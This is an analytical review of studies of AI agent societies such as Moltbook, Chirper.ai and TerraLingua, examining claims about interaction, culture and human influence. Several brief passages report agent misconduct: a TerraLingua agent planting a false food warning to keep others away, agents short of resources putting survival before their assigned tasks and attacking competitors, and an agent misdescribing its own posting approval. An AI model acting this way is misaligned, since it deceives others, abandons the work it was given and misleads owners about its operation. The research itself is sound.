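After the limits of 8 February, new agents' average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, while their average posts barely changed (3.8 to 3.6). Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the drop to the limits, but an influx of bots could also explain it. In Ayan's data, 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February alone, and 96% of that day's posts were token operations. Bots that mint tokens and never comment would lower average actions in this way even if no agent obeyed the limits. The limits also allowed only three posts on the first day, and the new average was 3.6, so some agents must have exceeded them.

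The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Daily cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell from 24,055 to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. All other posts therefore fell by about 79%, nearly as much as the cryptocurrency posts, so most of the drop probably had nothing to do with the ban. By the end of the month, cryptocurrency's share had risen to 53.1%.

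The last edit doesn't fit the distinction between hard limits and soft guidance. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the halving of posts to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which is advice, but agents hardly reacted to the new explicit steps. The share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, although replying was now the top priority. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% after the checklist told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. Four days may be too short to see an effect, but so far there is no evidence that a reply step produces conversation.

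The platform's design is still a plausible reason why agents don't return to their own threads. If an agent saves only the time of its last visit and its checklist doesn't mention replies, nothing prompts it to go back. Shekkizhar and Earle also point to the lack of a shared task and of a system for taking turns. Both explanations suggest the same models might converse more on a differently designed site.

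A randomised experiment could settle this by telling a random half of the agents to reply to any comments on their posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) came close. It ran its own agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and gave them a custom checklist that began with that instruction. But all the agents had the same checklist, so the experiment can't show what difference that step made.

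### Chirper.ai, where agents had built-in memory

Chirper.ai, the older network for agents, gave each agent a memory of its own posts and actions, and a way to look up posts that tagged it. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) studied 32,000 of its agents over about a year and found that 42.8% of follows were mutual, similar to the share in human networks. That figure isn't comparable with Moltbook's 3.3%, because two agents can follow each other without ever talking.

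Hashemi and Macy also found signs of influence. Agents' posts moved away from the descriptions they had started with, and agents that followed one another became more alike the longer they were connected. Connected agents also grew more alike among the 4,805 that had no starting description. But if all agents on a platform drift toward the same subjects, connected agents will grow more alike even if they ignore each other. To distinguish influence from shared drift, the researchers would need to track unconnected pairs over the same months. They describe their findings as consistent with influence but do not claim to have shown that it caused the changes.

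*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared Chirper.ai with Mastodon, a network used mainly by people. Chirper.ai's agents looked far more sociable, naming another account in 31.3% of their texts, against 3.3% on Mastodon. But many of the accounts they named didn't exist. The researchers checked 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from their data and found that 99.83% matched no existing account. Their summary wrongly applies this percentage to all mentions, including those of accounts already in their data. Some of the failures were formatting errors, in which an agent ran a real account's name into the next word.

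The agents' comments depended on what they were answering. Under abusive posts, an average of 16.7% of comments were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. Abusive comments were also closer in meaning to the post when the post was abusive, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as parroting. Owners could direct their agents to comment on particular posts, so people may have caused some of the difference. Still, an eightfold difference is hard to explain if agents ignore what they read, though repeating an insult adds nothing to a discussion.

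## The view that agents can build a culture of their own

Moltbook gives agents little reason to keep each other's ideas and few places to keep them. Posts sink down the feed, and nothing happens to an agent that ignores good advice. Researchers who think agents can build a culture blame these conditions for the lack of one on Moltbook. They expect innovations to accumulate where agents can leave lasting objects for each other and where bad decisions have consequences for them.

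A running model retains nothing new beyond its limited context, so culture can accumulate only outside the model, where later agents can find and change it. Cultural evolution also needs accurate copying, a tendency to keep helpful changes, and further improvement of whatever survives. Written objects solve the copying problem. Scarcity is supposed to help with selection, because agents that need food have a reason to keep a good food map and discard a bad one. There is evidence that scarcity at least changes behaviour. *OpenLife* (2026) cites a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors.

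### Villages, taxes and a religion

*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, placed groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. Its findings about culture come from a single run with 500 agents. The runs it became known for, with over 1,000 agents, overloaded the game server and left some agents unresponsive.

The evidence on roles comes from villages of 30 agents, all with the same personality and the same instruction to survive and build an efficient village. Within 20 minutes they settled into lasting roles such as farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the software module that let agents form impressions of each other, the agents' roles became alike and didn't last. This is good evidence that agents can adjust to one another, contrary to the side-by-side view. But the roles are familiar and depended on the prompt. Agents told to build an artistic society became curators,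 and those told to build a martial one became scouts.

In another experiment, a law required 25 villagers to hand over 20% of their belongings at each tax collection. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and the villagers then voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers kept the law fixed, payments stayed the same. The villagers could therefore change a rule and follow the new one, but the researchers had supplied the original law, the voting system and the official who ran it.

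The 500-agent run included 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, whose prompts strongly motivated them to convert others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. But an agent counted as a direct convert if it wrote "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it wrote "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that rejected the religion by name would therefore have counted as a convert. Converts were also never removed from the total, so it could not fall.

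Altera's researchers concede that their agents cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing, because the underlying models learned from existing human knowledge.

### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied a much simpler kind of culture. Two agents, paired at random from a group of 24, each chose a letter from the same list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

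Over 20 to 40 runs per model, some letters won much more often than others. Drift could also produce agreement, since random copying ends with only one letter in use, but every letter should then win equally often. A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how one letter can gain an advantage. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 56.3% of the time in its third. The model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Small differences like this then spread through the group.

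The groups could also abandon an established convention when the researchers added enough agents that always played the other letter. The share required ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code keeps only the matching word after a success, which makes repetition trivial.

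Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that contamination from training data is a real problem, but argue that it can't explain these results. When asked whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. If agents had acted on that belief and stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorising how the game ends also doesn't explain how a minority can reverse a settled convention. This convincingly explains why a particular letter wins. The agents may still have learned from their training data that matching a partner is a good strategy, but people learn such things too. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research showing that economics students are more likely to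 reach the predicted outcome in coordination games.

Either way, the result is one letter from a list that the researchers supplied. The choice carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and no agent develops it further. Conventions are useful because everyone follows the same one, so they show that agents can coordinate but involve almost no novelty. Agents can also coordinate outside games designed for it. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that agents with a common goal had communicated and collaborated without anyone asking them to.

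### The world of TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, is the most direct attempt to combine lasting objects with scarcity. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and 100 turns to live. Every turn uses one unit, and food restores energy. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or turns. It can do one thing per turn, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour, stealing some, having offspring or handling an artifact. Having offspring uses 50 units, and the offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of their parent's personality traits. A run ends after 3,000 turns, or earlier if all the agents die.

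Agents see only nearby squares and can send messages to their neighbours. Each turn, they rewrite a short note to themselves. In the standard setup, they remember only this note and the previous turn. The prompt gives them "no set goal" and suggests exploring, cooperating, competing or fighting. They all run on a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason.

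An artifact is a named text of up to 500 tokens that stays on a square for as long as its maker chooses, possibly forever. An agent on the same square can read, edit, take or destroy it. One agent left path markers to find its own way, and others later used them to find food. Another left a false warning that the south had little food, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep others out of its way. In one run, artifacts containing orders for everyone to report to a "command hub" were followed by a series of manifestos for freedom.

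This differs from the closed conversations of Kong and colleagues in several ways. No outside text comes in, but the simulator keeps supplying new facts, such as where food has appeared, and agents in different places see different things. A false statement about food can lead to an agent's death. Agents also keep dying, and their private notes disappear with them, which should interrupt the feedback loop in which a model copies its own earlier phrases. A text can outlast its author only if it has been left somewhere in the world or another agent repeats it.

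### How the researchers traced descent

Anthropic's Claude models did most of the analysis after each run, so agents couldn't adapt their writing to suit the judge. To trace descent, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each artifact along with what its maker had seen, remembered and thought. The model chose the artifact's ancestors from a list of earlier artifacts and rated its confidence in each. An ancestor is any artifact that the maker reused, extended, modified or took inspiration from. The researchers kept links with a confidence of at least 0.7 and defined an artifact's depth as the length of the longest chain leading to it from an artifact without ancestors.

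In one chain, notes about first meetings led to proposals for collaboration, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that drew on separate food maps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier ones in the same run, and the researchers averaged five ratings. They measured complexity without a judge, by adding scores for the rarity of the text's words, its size after compression, its improbability under GPT-2, and the nesting of its sentences.

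They compared the standard setup, Core, with seven variations, running each five times. The table shows five of the eight conditions. The last column is the average maximum depth divided by the average duration, which adjusts only roughly for duration because depth need not grow steadily.

| Condition | Difference from Core | Turns survived | Artifacts per agent | Greatest depth | Depth per 100 turns |
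|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 | 10.5 |
| No Motivation | Prompt gives only the rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 | 9.6 |
| Long Memory | Agents see the last 20 turns | 755 | 2.84 | 200 | 26.5 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and the last 20 turns | 419 | 3.70 | 102 | 24.4 |
| Inert | Agents cannot see artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 | 2.3 |

One of the other three conditions removed personality traits, and another deducted ten units of energy for every artifact. The third, Creative, told agents to innovate. Its agents made 9.62 artifacts each but neglected food and offspring, and their populations died out after 108 turns on average.

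### Memory, artifacts and scarcity

The comparison between Core and Inert supports the claim about artifacts. Chains grew more than three times as deep in Core, where agents could see what others had left, even though the Inert populations had more time. Inert's depth of 51 is surprising, since nobody there could read any artifacts. Agents may have developed ideas from their own notes and messages, or the judge may have found links that didn't exist. Inert is therefore a rough baseline for the chain depth the method finds when agents can't read artifacts.

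Depth still doesn't measure how many improvements were made. Core's 1,671 turns span about 17 full lifetimes, so a chain of 175 gained roughly ten links per lifetime. Some of these links may come from a single agent updating its own diary, because the judge also traced the ancestry of edits. Long chains are also sensitive to mistakes. Even if 99% of links were correct and errors were independent, a chain of 175 would have only a 17% chance of having no false links.

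A longer private memory seems to have harmed survival while helping agents build on earlier artifacts. Long Memory's populations died out sooner and produced fewer artifacts per agent, so the researchers conclude that cultural growth depends on storing memory in the world rather than on longer contexts. But Long Memory also had the deepest chains. Core comes out ahead in the main text, where the researchers divide depths by the maximum in each run, but this removes the difference in absolute depth.

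Scarcity has the weakest support. Abundance also gave agents the longer memory, so the proper comparison is with Long Memory, not Core. Populations with plentiful food lasted little more than half as long, and their chains were about half as deep, but the depth per 100 turns was nearly the same (24.4 and 26.5). Scarcity may have kept these populations alive longer, but there's little sign that it made agents better at building on each other's work.

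Five runs per condition are enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Core and Inert, if it appears in most runs, but too few to rank the conditions in between.

### Did the culture help its members?

The Inert populations, which couldn't read any artifacts, lived longest, averaging 2,251 turns against Core's 1,671. If artifacts stored useful knowledge, the populations that could read them should have lived longer. The researchers suggest that Inert's agents had less to process. Artifacts also take up turns that an agent could spend looking for food. Some maps and guides may still have been valuable, but any benefit was too small to outweigh the drawbacks of having artifacts.

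Greater complexity also doesn't show that agents were improving on earlier work. Creative had the most complex artifacts, scoring 0.73 against 0.68 for Core and 0.60 for Inert, but its populations lasted barely longer than one lifetime. A prompt asking for innovation was evidently enough to raise complexity. Longer texts also tend to score higher because they are larger after compression, and random characters could score well on everything except sentence structure.

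Because noise can look novel, the researchers look for lasting populations, deep chains and high complexity together, and find that Core combines them best. This is a better standard than novelty alone, but it doesn't require later artifacts to work better than earlier ones. The researchers also didn't run a neutral version in which agents built on a randomly chosen artifact within reach, so an artifact may have many descendants simply because it lay near food, where many agents passed. A direct test would start new populations with the artifacts from the end of an old run, with scrambled copies, or with none, and compare how long the populations survive.

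### Inventions or recombinations?

Most artifacts scored zero for novelty, and only 0.21% of those in Core scored above 4.2. Even a high score is weak evidence of novelty outside the run. One artifact, "Hello, I'm alive!", scored 5 because it appeared on the first turn, with nothing to compare it to. Every run has such firsts, so short runs can have a larger share of novel artifacts than long ones. This may partly explain Abundance's 1.06% share, although Creative had even shorter runs and a share of only 0.19%.

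The judge's ratings also don't show whether an invention works. The judge gave a 4 to an "Energy Sharing Hub" that was supposed to transfer ten units of energy when activated, although artifacts in TerraLingua are only text and cannot transfer anything. No automatic checker tests whether artifacts do what their descriptions claim. The researchers defend their method by citing its explicit criteria, repeated ratings and comparisons between conditions, and they admit that the judge can misclassify events. Repeated ratings reduce random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. The researchers also announce a comparison with human assessments but report no figures for how well the two agreed.

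Many of the more impressive artifacts probably recombine training data, since wikis, manifestos and rules for sharing resources are common in human writing. A guide to dividing work by personality used the trait names from the researchers' prompts. Agents also left farewells, such as "Final breath: The journey was short", which received a 4.2. *Time Without Death* (2026) argues that agents can learn to leave records and imitate the language of mourning after seeing enough others die, and that an assigned lifespan isn't real mortality if someone outside can reset it. That last objection matters less here, because a map can outlast the agent that made it even if a programmer could bring that agent back.

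The researchers reply that their scores measure how an artifact differs from earlier ones in its own world, not whether it is original in an absolute sense. They regard the models' knowledge of human culture as an advantage, and compare the many near-copies to the small refinements by which human culture mostly advances. This is a fair defence of a claim about reuse, but it doesn't show whether the agents invented anything that people hadn't.

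Some artifacts contained information that can't have come from training, such as the note "Food is at (6,6)", because the simulator placed food at random. The judge's scheme puts such notes in the lowest of four categories, "routine and informational", and reserves the highest for rules and manifestos, which the models could most easily have written from memory.

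## The view that people supply the novelty

TerraLingua's researchers wrote all of its prompts, so they could recognise their own words when agents repeated them. On Moltbook, thousands of owners write instructions that outsiders never see. A post that looks like an agent's own idea may therefore come from a person, and according to this view, most of the material that looks original does.

Owners can contribute by dictating a post word for word, asking for a post on a certain subject, or giving the agent unusual interests and then leaving it alone. The agent adds nothing of its own to a dictated post, but an agent given unusual interests still has to find something to say about them. Evidence that owners do one of these things does not show that they do the others.

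### Posting times as evidence of a person

OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this difference to separate agents that run on their own from agents that people prompt. The measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its coefficient of variation is 0.18. The second posts in a burst and then again the next morning, leaving gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its mean gap is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.8 and its coefficient is 1.44. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

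Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts by 10 February, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of posting accounts had written too little to classify.

The timing of an agent's posts doesn't show who chose the words. An owner might tell the agent at midnight to post whatever it likes, which would make the timing irregular but leave the content to the agent. Another owner might write a slogan into the agent's instructions and let it post variations every four hours, which would look autonomous even though the owner supplied the message.

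Li also checked whether irregular posters used more promotional language, more reports of finished tasks or more forced talk about being an AI, and found no significant association (p = 0.20). Irregular posting wasn't significantly associated with the type of owner account either (p = 0.42). In the abstract of the paper's first version, Li wrote that the timing signal "converges with" content and ownership indicators. The revised paper treats timing and content as separate aspects of human involvement. If that is right, posting times can't show whether people supplied the ideas, as the fourth view claims they did.

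### Scheduled agents that look irregular

An agent can also post irregularly when nobody is prompting it, because Moltbook's checklist lets it visit without posting. If an agent visits at fixed intervals and posts at random on a share p of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − p). It therefore counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half of them has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group.

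A change to the site's instructions can push an agent that follows them over the upper threshold. On 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers, the instructions switched from a visit every four hours to one every half hour. An agent that posted on every visit, for five days at each interval, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.24 and be classified as human-influenced.

Li checks the method mainly against a shutdown of Moltbook. The site went offline for about 44 hours after the security company Wiz found its database open to anyone. (The paper gives the start as 1 February in one place, which fits 44 hours, and as 31 January in others, which would make it 68.) Every agent then needed a new access key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that the agents people were actively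 prompting came back first.

The shutdown could have produced much of this difference. An agent with thirty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of 1.34. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but not those spanning the shutdown, so an otherwise perfectly regular agent that posted before the shutdown and returned promptly afterward could count as irregular.

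A second result supports the same conclusion. When Li used only posts from 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of accounts were autonomous. The paper attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did, but that explanation contradicts the first inference. Both figures make sense if the gap makes regular agents look irregular in the longer record. Recomputing the coefficients without the gap would be an easy way to check this.

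### Six viral themes

For each of six themes that had attracted press attention, Li found the first post or comment containing related keywords and compared the theme's share of content before and after the shutdown. Li attributed a theme to people if its first author was irregular or if its share had fallen by more than half, unless Moltbook's instruction file had suggested the theme.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
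|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | People |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.88-fold | People |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48-fold | People |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.22-fold | People |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Platform's suggestion |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

None of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify only four of the first authors. If timing has nothing to do with who starts a viral theme, and 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, the chance that none of four first authors would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The result is therefore no evidence that people start viral themes more often than agents do.

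The falls after the restart are not much better evidence. The phrase "my human" fell further than three of the four themes Li attributes to people, even though the platform had suggested the phrase. Tens of thousands of new accounts also joined after the restart, and a theme's share falls when newcomers write about something else. The keywords were also broad. "Existence" counted towards consciousness, and "humans are" counted towards hostility to humans, whatever words followed.

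The text of Crustafarianism's founding post reveals little about whether a person or an agent wrote it. The post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li takes this deliberate absurdity as a sign that a person wrote it, but language models also write parodies easily. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the founding agent's owner says the agent started the religion "while I slept". Owners have a reason to say so, because a religion founded by a machine attracts more attention than one founded by a person. The agent's prompts and logs could show who wrote the post, but neither account includes them.

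People also supply content through the platform. In Moltbook's file, the site's designers suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem or discuss life as an agent. Only 2.46% of posts in Li's data matched these suggestions, but those posts averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. A reader who looked only at the top posts would therefore have seen the designers' ideas disproportionately often.

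### How many people stand behind the agents

The exposed database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. This ratio is based on registrations, and anyone could register many agents with a simple script. Only 55,932 accounts had posted anything by 10 February. Later, when Lai and colleagues listed 845 long-running agents for a survey, each had a different owner account. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that a few people steer most of the agents that keep writing.

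The open database also let outsiders post as any agent, so even when an agent's owner is known, that owner may not be responsible for a particular early post.

In a few cases the human role is much clearer. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial dataset, nearly all on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which Li takes as a sign of a single operator running a script. Yet their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, with an average similarity of 0.157 compared with 0.258. A person probably organised these comments, but a model working through different prompts may have produced the variety, which was of no use to anyone reading the threads.

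### What an agent writes when nobody dictates

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested this more directly by asking his own copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook. He reports in *Best Of Moltbook* that its comments were "pretty similar to all the others". He also points out that comments appeared too quickly for people to have typed them all. An agent can therefore write an ordinary Moltbook comment itself once someone tells it to join. But Alexander tested only one agent, and the result covers only typical comments. He warns that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a person.

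A few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander described more visible signs of owners' involvement. Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and the app it preferred turned out to be its owner's product. Agents also announced websites and services they had supposedly built, but every one Alexander had seen showed signs of "a human hand".

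Owners can also influence what an agent says without intending to. One Indonesian-speaking owner used an agent to remind the family to pray, and on Moltbook the agent began to comment on memory and identity from an Islamic perspective. Eudaemon_0 then took up *ikhlas*, an Islamic term for sincerity, and applied it to the question of whether agents mean what they write. The term came from the owner's daily life, but nothing suggests that the owner had asked for writing about whether agents are sincere.

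This case also counts against the view that agents exchange nothing, though the result was unimpressive, as Eudaemon_0 then mentioned ikhlas everywhere. Alexander suspects that Eudaemon_0's messaging app kept the other agent's words permanently in its prompt.

### What owners of varied agents do

Lai and colleagues found that agents' output tends to narrow over several weeks. To learn why some agents stayed varied, they asked owners what they did. They considered only agents that posted at fairly regular intervals, which probably left out many that people prompted by hand. Their study is therefore mostly about how owners set up and steer agents rather than posts they dictated.

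The researchers approached owners of 50 agents that ranked high on both within-agent diversity and peer distinctiveness, and owners of 50 more typical agents. Eleven owners gave interviews. One, whose agent was among the most varied, had discussed books, culture and personal matters with it at length and said, "I gave my agent a library card". Another first focused the agent on the cost of food, then widened its focus to finance when it kept answering the same kind of post. The owner of a less varied agent "didn't really care too much" what it said as long as it earned upvotes and avoided spam flags.

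The interviews suggest that variety and distinctiveness depend on different kinds of material. Two agents ranked at the 98.8th percentile for variety but only at the 55th and 59th for distinctiveness. Their owners had given them broad but familiar material, such as history, philosophy and current events. The owners of the most distinctive agents had supplied odder material, including an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and one of these owners advised, "Feed it something that is not about AI".

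A survey then tested some of these ideas with 53 owners, 18.6% of those invited. All their agents were above the median for distinctiveness, while 35 were above the median for variety and 18 were below it. Among owners of the more varied agents, 68.6% judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 38.9% of the other owners (p = 0.046).

Owners of more varied agents and owners of less varied agents intervened about equally often. About 94% of each group had changed their agent's setup, and 68.6% of the first group and 61.1% of the second made changes at least weekly. The groups differed in what they had changed most recently. Owners of more varied agents were more likely to have changed the model settings, tools or information sources (39.4% against 5.9%, p = 0.018). Owners of less varied agents were more likely to have changed the stored context or memory (47.1% against 18.2%).

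These results are suggestive but fragile. If one fewer owner of a varied agent had chosen originality, that difference would no longer have been significant. The survey also compared the groups on many other questions, so a few p-values just below 0.05 could easily occur by chance. The category that best separates the groups combines model settings with information sources, and a different model could make an agent more varied without any new ideas from its owner.

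Even a solid correlation wouldn't show which caused which, because owners may learn to value originality after their agents happen to produce it. Lai and colleagues also told several interviewees during recruitment that their agents had seemed distinctive, which may have encouraged them to talk about novelty. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight worked in technology. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted posts themselves, so some of the variety could still come from posts they dictated.

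Researchers also cannot rely on the agents to describe their owners' role. One interviewee's agent wrote that it could not post replies without his approval, but he said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

Researchers could separate the effect of the owner's material from the effect of the model by giving identical agents randomly assigned source material, some of it unusual and some already common on Moltbook. If the fourth view is right, the agents with unusual material should write more distinctive posts and keep doing so.

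### Do varied agents make their neighbours more varied?

If owners bring in new material, other people's agents might benefit too. Lai and colleagues examined 89 Moltbook communities over 439 community-weeks, each with at least 50 active agents. They counted an agent as novel if it ranked in the top quarter for both variety and distinctiveness, then measured the diversity of the remaining agents' posts. The analysis controlled for stable differences between communities and for changes that affected the whole site in a given week.

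Each additional percentage point in the share of novel agents was associated with 0.0021 more diversity among the other agents (p = 0.037), or 0.34% of the average diversity. In a typical community, that share varied between 2.5% and 6.0% from week to week. A rise from 2.5% to 6.0% would be associated with only about 1.2% more diversity.

The association was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two. An event in the news could also explain the association, by giving novel agents and their neighbours more to write about in the same week. Lai and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

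### Mixing people and models by design

Experiments can control who takes part. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared three networks of story writers, one of people, one of GPT-4o agents and one of both. Each network was a grid of 25 positions and ran for 25 rounds. In every round, the writer at each position chose a story from the neighbouring positions, elaborated on it and passed it on. Participants did not know whether a story came from a person or a model.

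All three networks started with the same short story about a man named John, who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the door. The experiment used 879 people, each of whom contributed once, and 996 calls to GPT-4o. The researchers describe the mixed network as half human, but people filled 254 of its 625 places (41%).

The researchers compared the words in each story, giving more weight to distinctive words, and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories. A separate group of people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

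| Network | Average creativity | Average diversity | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 0.823 | Not stated |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | 0.880 | −0.034 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.860 | +0.098 |

The GPT-4o network began with the most diverse stories but gradually narrowed towards dreams, space and celestial dancing. The mixed network began about as diverse as the human one and ended as the most diverse of the three, but raters gave its stories the lowest average creativity score.

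Part of the mixed network's rise may reflect its starting point. People tended to keep John, the cat and the keys, so early stories in the mixed network resembled one another and had more room to diverge than GPT-4o's, which had dropped the original plot almost at once. The measure also counts words rather than meanings. Each condition had 625 stories, exactly what 25 positions produce over 25 rounds, so there was only one network of each kind. Stories within a network descend from one another, and a second mixed network might have developed differently.

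*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, again found the most diversity in mixed networks, this time along with high creativity. People in mixed networks also wrote more diverse stories than people who worked only with other people. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, brought part of the benefit without any people. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a conference abstract on these experiments by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, reports that the AI agents also stayed more diverse when they worked with people.

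These results support including people, but not quite for the reason the fourth view gives. In the story networks, the models introduced most of the new material, while people kept characters and objects from one story to the next. In the museum stories and paired co-writing, by contrast, people's turns were more novel than the models'.

In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to guess a target word. When people played alone, 86% of the words guessed in a game were distinct, compared with 58% in mixed groups and 37% in groups of AI agents. The agents kept guessing in one narrow area even though their scores stayed low. The people's higher figure may partly reflect random guessing, but they clearly supplied more of the variety here.

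Adding a person doesn't guarantee variety either. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without help, but 94% of the ideas overlapped with others when they used ChatGPT, and nine people separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Owners who ask the same model for something original may get much the same answer.

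Machines can also introduce an idea that people then preserve. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues review, researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a group solving a problem. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had discovered alone, and it persisted through four later, all-human generations. But these agents had learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and were not language agents.

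## Is Moltbook becoming more uniform?

In February 2026, Li and colleagues concluded in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that Moltbook's content was "defying homogenization". In September, Lai and colleagues reported semantic collapse on the same platform. They can both be right, because Li and colleagues compared whole days of posts during the site's first 12 days, while Lai and colleagues measured how individual agents' writing changed over weeks.

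### The first 12 days

Li and colleagues analysed 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 8 February, after removing any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. The stable daily averages and the turnover of phrases are weak evidence of lasting variety, because growth alone could keep the averages stable and the short observation window distorts the turnover. The low similarity between individual posts is better evidence that the content was varied, though the researchers had no human posts for comparison.

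Their cluster analysis tested whether posts were gathering into tighter groups while the platform as a whole stayed spread out. For each post, they averaged its similarity to the ten closest posts from the same day. These scores rose for about three days, as they would from the platform's growth alone, and then their distribution stayed almost the same until the data ended. This is evidence against rapid clustering, but it covers only about a week. The ten closest posts could also include the agent's own, so the test doesn't distinguish agents that repeat themselves from agents that resemble each other.

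Li and colleagues also looked for leaders and shared reference points. They ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives a high score to an agent that gets comments from other high-scoring agents. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and the top agents changed from day to day. The researchers then posted 45 questions in the voice of a newcomer, asking for posts to read and accounts to follow. Only 15 got comments, and only one got recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts. Moltbook evidently had no widely known figures, but a human forum less than two weeks old might not have any either. Agents that run on the same model can also write alike without having heard of each other.

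### Votes and conversations

Li and colleagues tested whether individual agents changed by splitting the history of every agent with at least ten posts into two halves and comparing the average meaning of each half. The averages moved only modestly, in no common direction, and not towards the platform-wide average. Agents with more posts moved less, partly because an average over many posts fluctuates less than an average over five.

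This test can miss narrowing. Suppose an agent alternates between posts about memory and posts about finance, then starts to combine the two subjects in every post. Its average hardly moves, but its posts have become much more alike.

The feedback test took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the most net upvotes and the three with the fewest. It then checked where the agent's next ten posts lay:

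net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

If an agent's average starts at a distance of 0.30 from both groups, and its next ten posts average 0.25 from the high-scoring group and 0.35 from the low-scoring one, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. The observed values centred on zero and largely overlapped with those from randomly shuffled votes, so agents don't seem to shift their posts strongly towards what earns votes. But Li and colleagues don't estimate the average difference between the observed and shuffled values, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

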